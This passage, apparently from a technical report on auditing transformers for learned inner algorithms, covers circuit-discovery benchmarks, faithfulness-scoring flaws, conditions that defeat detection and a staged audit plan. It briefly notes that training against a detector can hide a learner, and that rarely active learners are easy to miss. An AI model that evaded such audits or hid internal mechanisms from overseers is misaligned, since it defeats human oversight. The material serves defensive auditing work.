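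In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from earlier research on a language model. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs. Swapping the activations of a component with a role in the program had to change the output as the program required, while swapping those of any other component had to leave the output unchanged. Without the second requirement, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output.

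Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, was among the best. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, did poorly in its original form, but EAP-IG, a version that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC. The benchmark may have disadvantaged some methods, because its networks had unusually small gradients.

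*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported error rates for three methods on the same 16 networks. Precision is the share of reported connections that are real, and recall is the share of real connections that the method reports.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.30 |
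| EAP-IG | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLasso, based on sparse regression | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Even EAP-IG missed about half of the real connections on average, although each circuit had only two to eight of them. In one network, none of the three methods found any correct connections.

A better search might not solve this, because the usual score for circuits can also be wrong. To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals on all connections outside it and measure how closely the output matches the intact network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models. Across four methods, the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts had the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

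The choice of replacement signals made a large difference. Geng and colleagues altered the published circuit for a task in which a language model completes a range of years with a later year. The score ranked 4.4% of pairs of these altered versions wrongly when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings selected for this test, so replacing the signals around the circuit caused at least part of the problem. However, their standard for a better circuit also relied on replaced signals, so it does not independently measure what the intact network does. The known InterpBench circuits scored above 97% on this standard, which is some reassurance.

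An auditor who patches a weight estimate faces the same risk and should try more than one kind of replacement. Gradient-based shortcuts for estimating patching effects also need checking. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, near the end of training, these estimates were negatively correlated with the effects measured by actual patching.

These figures measure how well a method finds connections or ranks circuits. They don't measure how often it mistakes a recogniser for an estimator, so none of them is an error rate for detecting inner learners. InterpBench could be extended to help measure this. One of its programs, frac_prevs, calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are a particular symbol, which is close to the running frequency that a coin predictor needs. The same training procedure could perhaps plant ridge regression in a network, with the weight estimate as one of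 the values to swap.

Good results on such a benchmark may not carry over to large models, because the InterpBench networks are very small and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark mainly as a way to rule methods out, since a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on the most advanced language models.

### Conditions that defeat detection

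Most of the stricter tests need a candidate algorithm, and nobody can write one down for natural language as a whole. Lepori and colleagues point out that a full causal test requires a complete description of how all the intermediate quantities interact, which is possible for small tasks. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. The network could subtract the squares or multiply (a + b) by (a − b). Probes decoded the squares but not the sum or the difference, and the results of most causal tests also supported subtracting the squares. But the test that changes activations until a probe gives a different reading failed, as it did in their two-task network. A causal test can therefore fail even when there are only two candidates and the other evidence is consistent.

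An auditor can test a language model on artificial tasks whose solutions are known, as the hidden Markov experiments did, but the results apply only to those tasks. A model that estimates hidden Markov sources from their symbols may handle a conversation or a programming project differently.

A network may also combine several mechanisms, and their combined output can match that of an algorithm the network does not run. In the two-point regression example, least squares predicts 7.2 and one gradient step predicts 3.6. A network that averages the two predicts 5.4, the same as two gradient steps. Changing the data would expose this coincidence, but only if the auditor thought to test for it.

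A learner that is active only on some inputs is easy to miss. If it affects one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of them. The auditor would need about 3,000 inputs to reduce this chance to 5%. These figures hold only if the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in actual use, which the auditor may not know.

Learning from context can also disappear during outer training, as Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Their image-labelling task kept each character's label fixed, as one of Kapl and colleagues' tasks did, so a network could either read the label from the context or remember it.

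When Singh and colleagues tested the networks with randomly reassigned labels, accuracy rose early in training and later declined, even though the training loss kept falling. Most of their experiments ran for 50 million training steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Having more kinds of character slowed it, and a penalty on large weights may have prevented it. Networks could pass this test by copying, but the estimators in the Markov-chain experiments also faded, and Gibson and colleagues measured how long they lasted. Their lifetime grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K* − K)², where K is the number of chains and K* is a threshold, so halving the gap between K and K* made the estimators last about four times as long.

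An auditor should test the version that people will use and repeat the tests after any further training. If an earlier version contains a learning algorithm that later disappeared, it can serve as a control with the same architecture and training data.

Language models can also learn through text that they write. Suppose a model is given (1, 2) and (2, 5), writes "w is about 2.4", and later reads this note to predict y at x = 3. Its weights stay frozen, but the estimate is now in the text and not only in the activations. The text could be part of the model's written reasoning or a file that it opens days later. An auditor who studied the network only during the later prediction might find that it reads a number and multiplies it by x, and would miss the learning.

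The auditor can also apply patching to the text itself. If the model relies on the note, changing it from 2.4 to 1 should change the prediction from 7.2 to 3. If the prediction stays at 7.2, the model may have recalculated the estimate from the original examples, so the auditor should repeat the test without them. An audit of such a system has to cover the network, its notes, and whatever software stores them.

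Finally, training a network against a detector can weaken the signal that the detector measures without removing the learner.

### A possible order of tests

An auditor could start with the cheapest tests and make a stronger claim only after each further stage.

| Stage | Test | What a positive result lets the auditor say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Examine the architecture and look for written reasoning or stored notes | "This system has a place where it could keep an estimate." |
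| 2. Adaptation | Give it tasks with new parameters in every prompt, and vary the labels and the number of examples | "It adapts to tasks of this kind from its input." |
| 3. Prediction matching | Compare it with candidate algorithms where their predictions differ, including data outside the usual range | "On these data, it behaves more like this algorithm than the others tested." |
| 4. Probing | Look for the candidate's estimate, with the same probe on control networks and on stored examples | "Its activations contain more of this estimate than the controls can explain." |
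| 5. Patching | Change the estimate and check many queries, using several kinds of replacement | "On these tasks, it uses an estimate that it obtained from the input." |
| 6. Steps | Follow the calculation through the layers and compare the weights with the candidate's | "It computes the estimate by this method." |

Stage 5 is the first stage where the evidence covers all four parts of the working criterion for an inner learner. An auditor needs stage 6 only to name the algorithm. A layer like MesaNet's solves a regression by design, but the auditor still needs the later stages to find out what the regression estimates and how the network uses it.

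The auditor should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* recommends numerical thresholds because a claim that misses its threshold has clearly failed, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. For patching, a threshold might be that 90% of predictions fall within a stated distance of the value that the new estimate implies. The auditor should apply the same threshold to the control networks.

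Outside auditors without access to activations have to stop after stage 3. They can report that a system adapts to new tasks and which algorithm its predictions resemble, but not that it uses a particular internal estimate. The same standard applies to *system cards*, in which developers describe their models' tests and risks. Scores on few-shot tasks or long documents are at most evidence of adaptation. To support a claim about an inner learner, a system card or an outside evaluator's report would have to specify the version tested, the testers' access and the results on control networks.

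If a patch fails, the auditor can search for a better direction. Emneby and colleagues did this in Llama-2-7B after changes along the unregularised probe's direction had no effect. They took the 100 principal components to which the probe gave the most weight and searched for a combination that would change the output. They found none, which made it less likely that they had tested the wrong combination. But those components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search was incomplete.

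A negative result is weak evidence if the test misses many learners. With the invented rates from the first example, a negative result would lower the probability of a learner from 10% to 1.4%. If the test detected only 30% of learners, the probability would fall only to 8.9%. Before reporting a negative result, the auditor therefore has to show that the test finds planted learners in networks similar to the one under audit.
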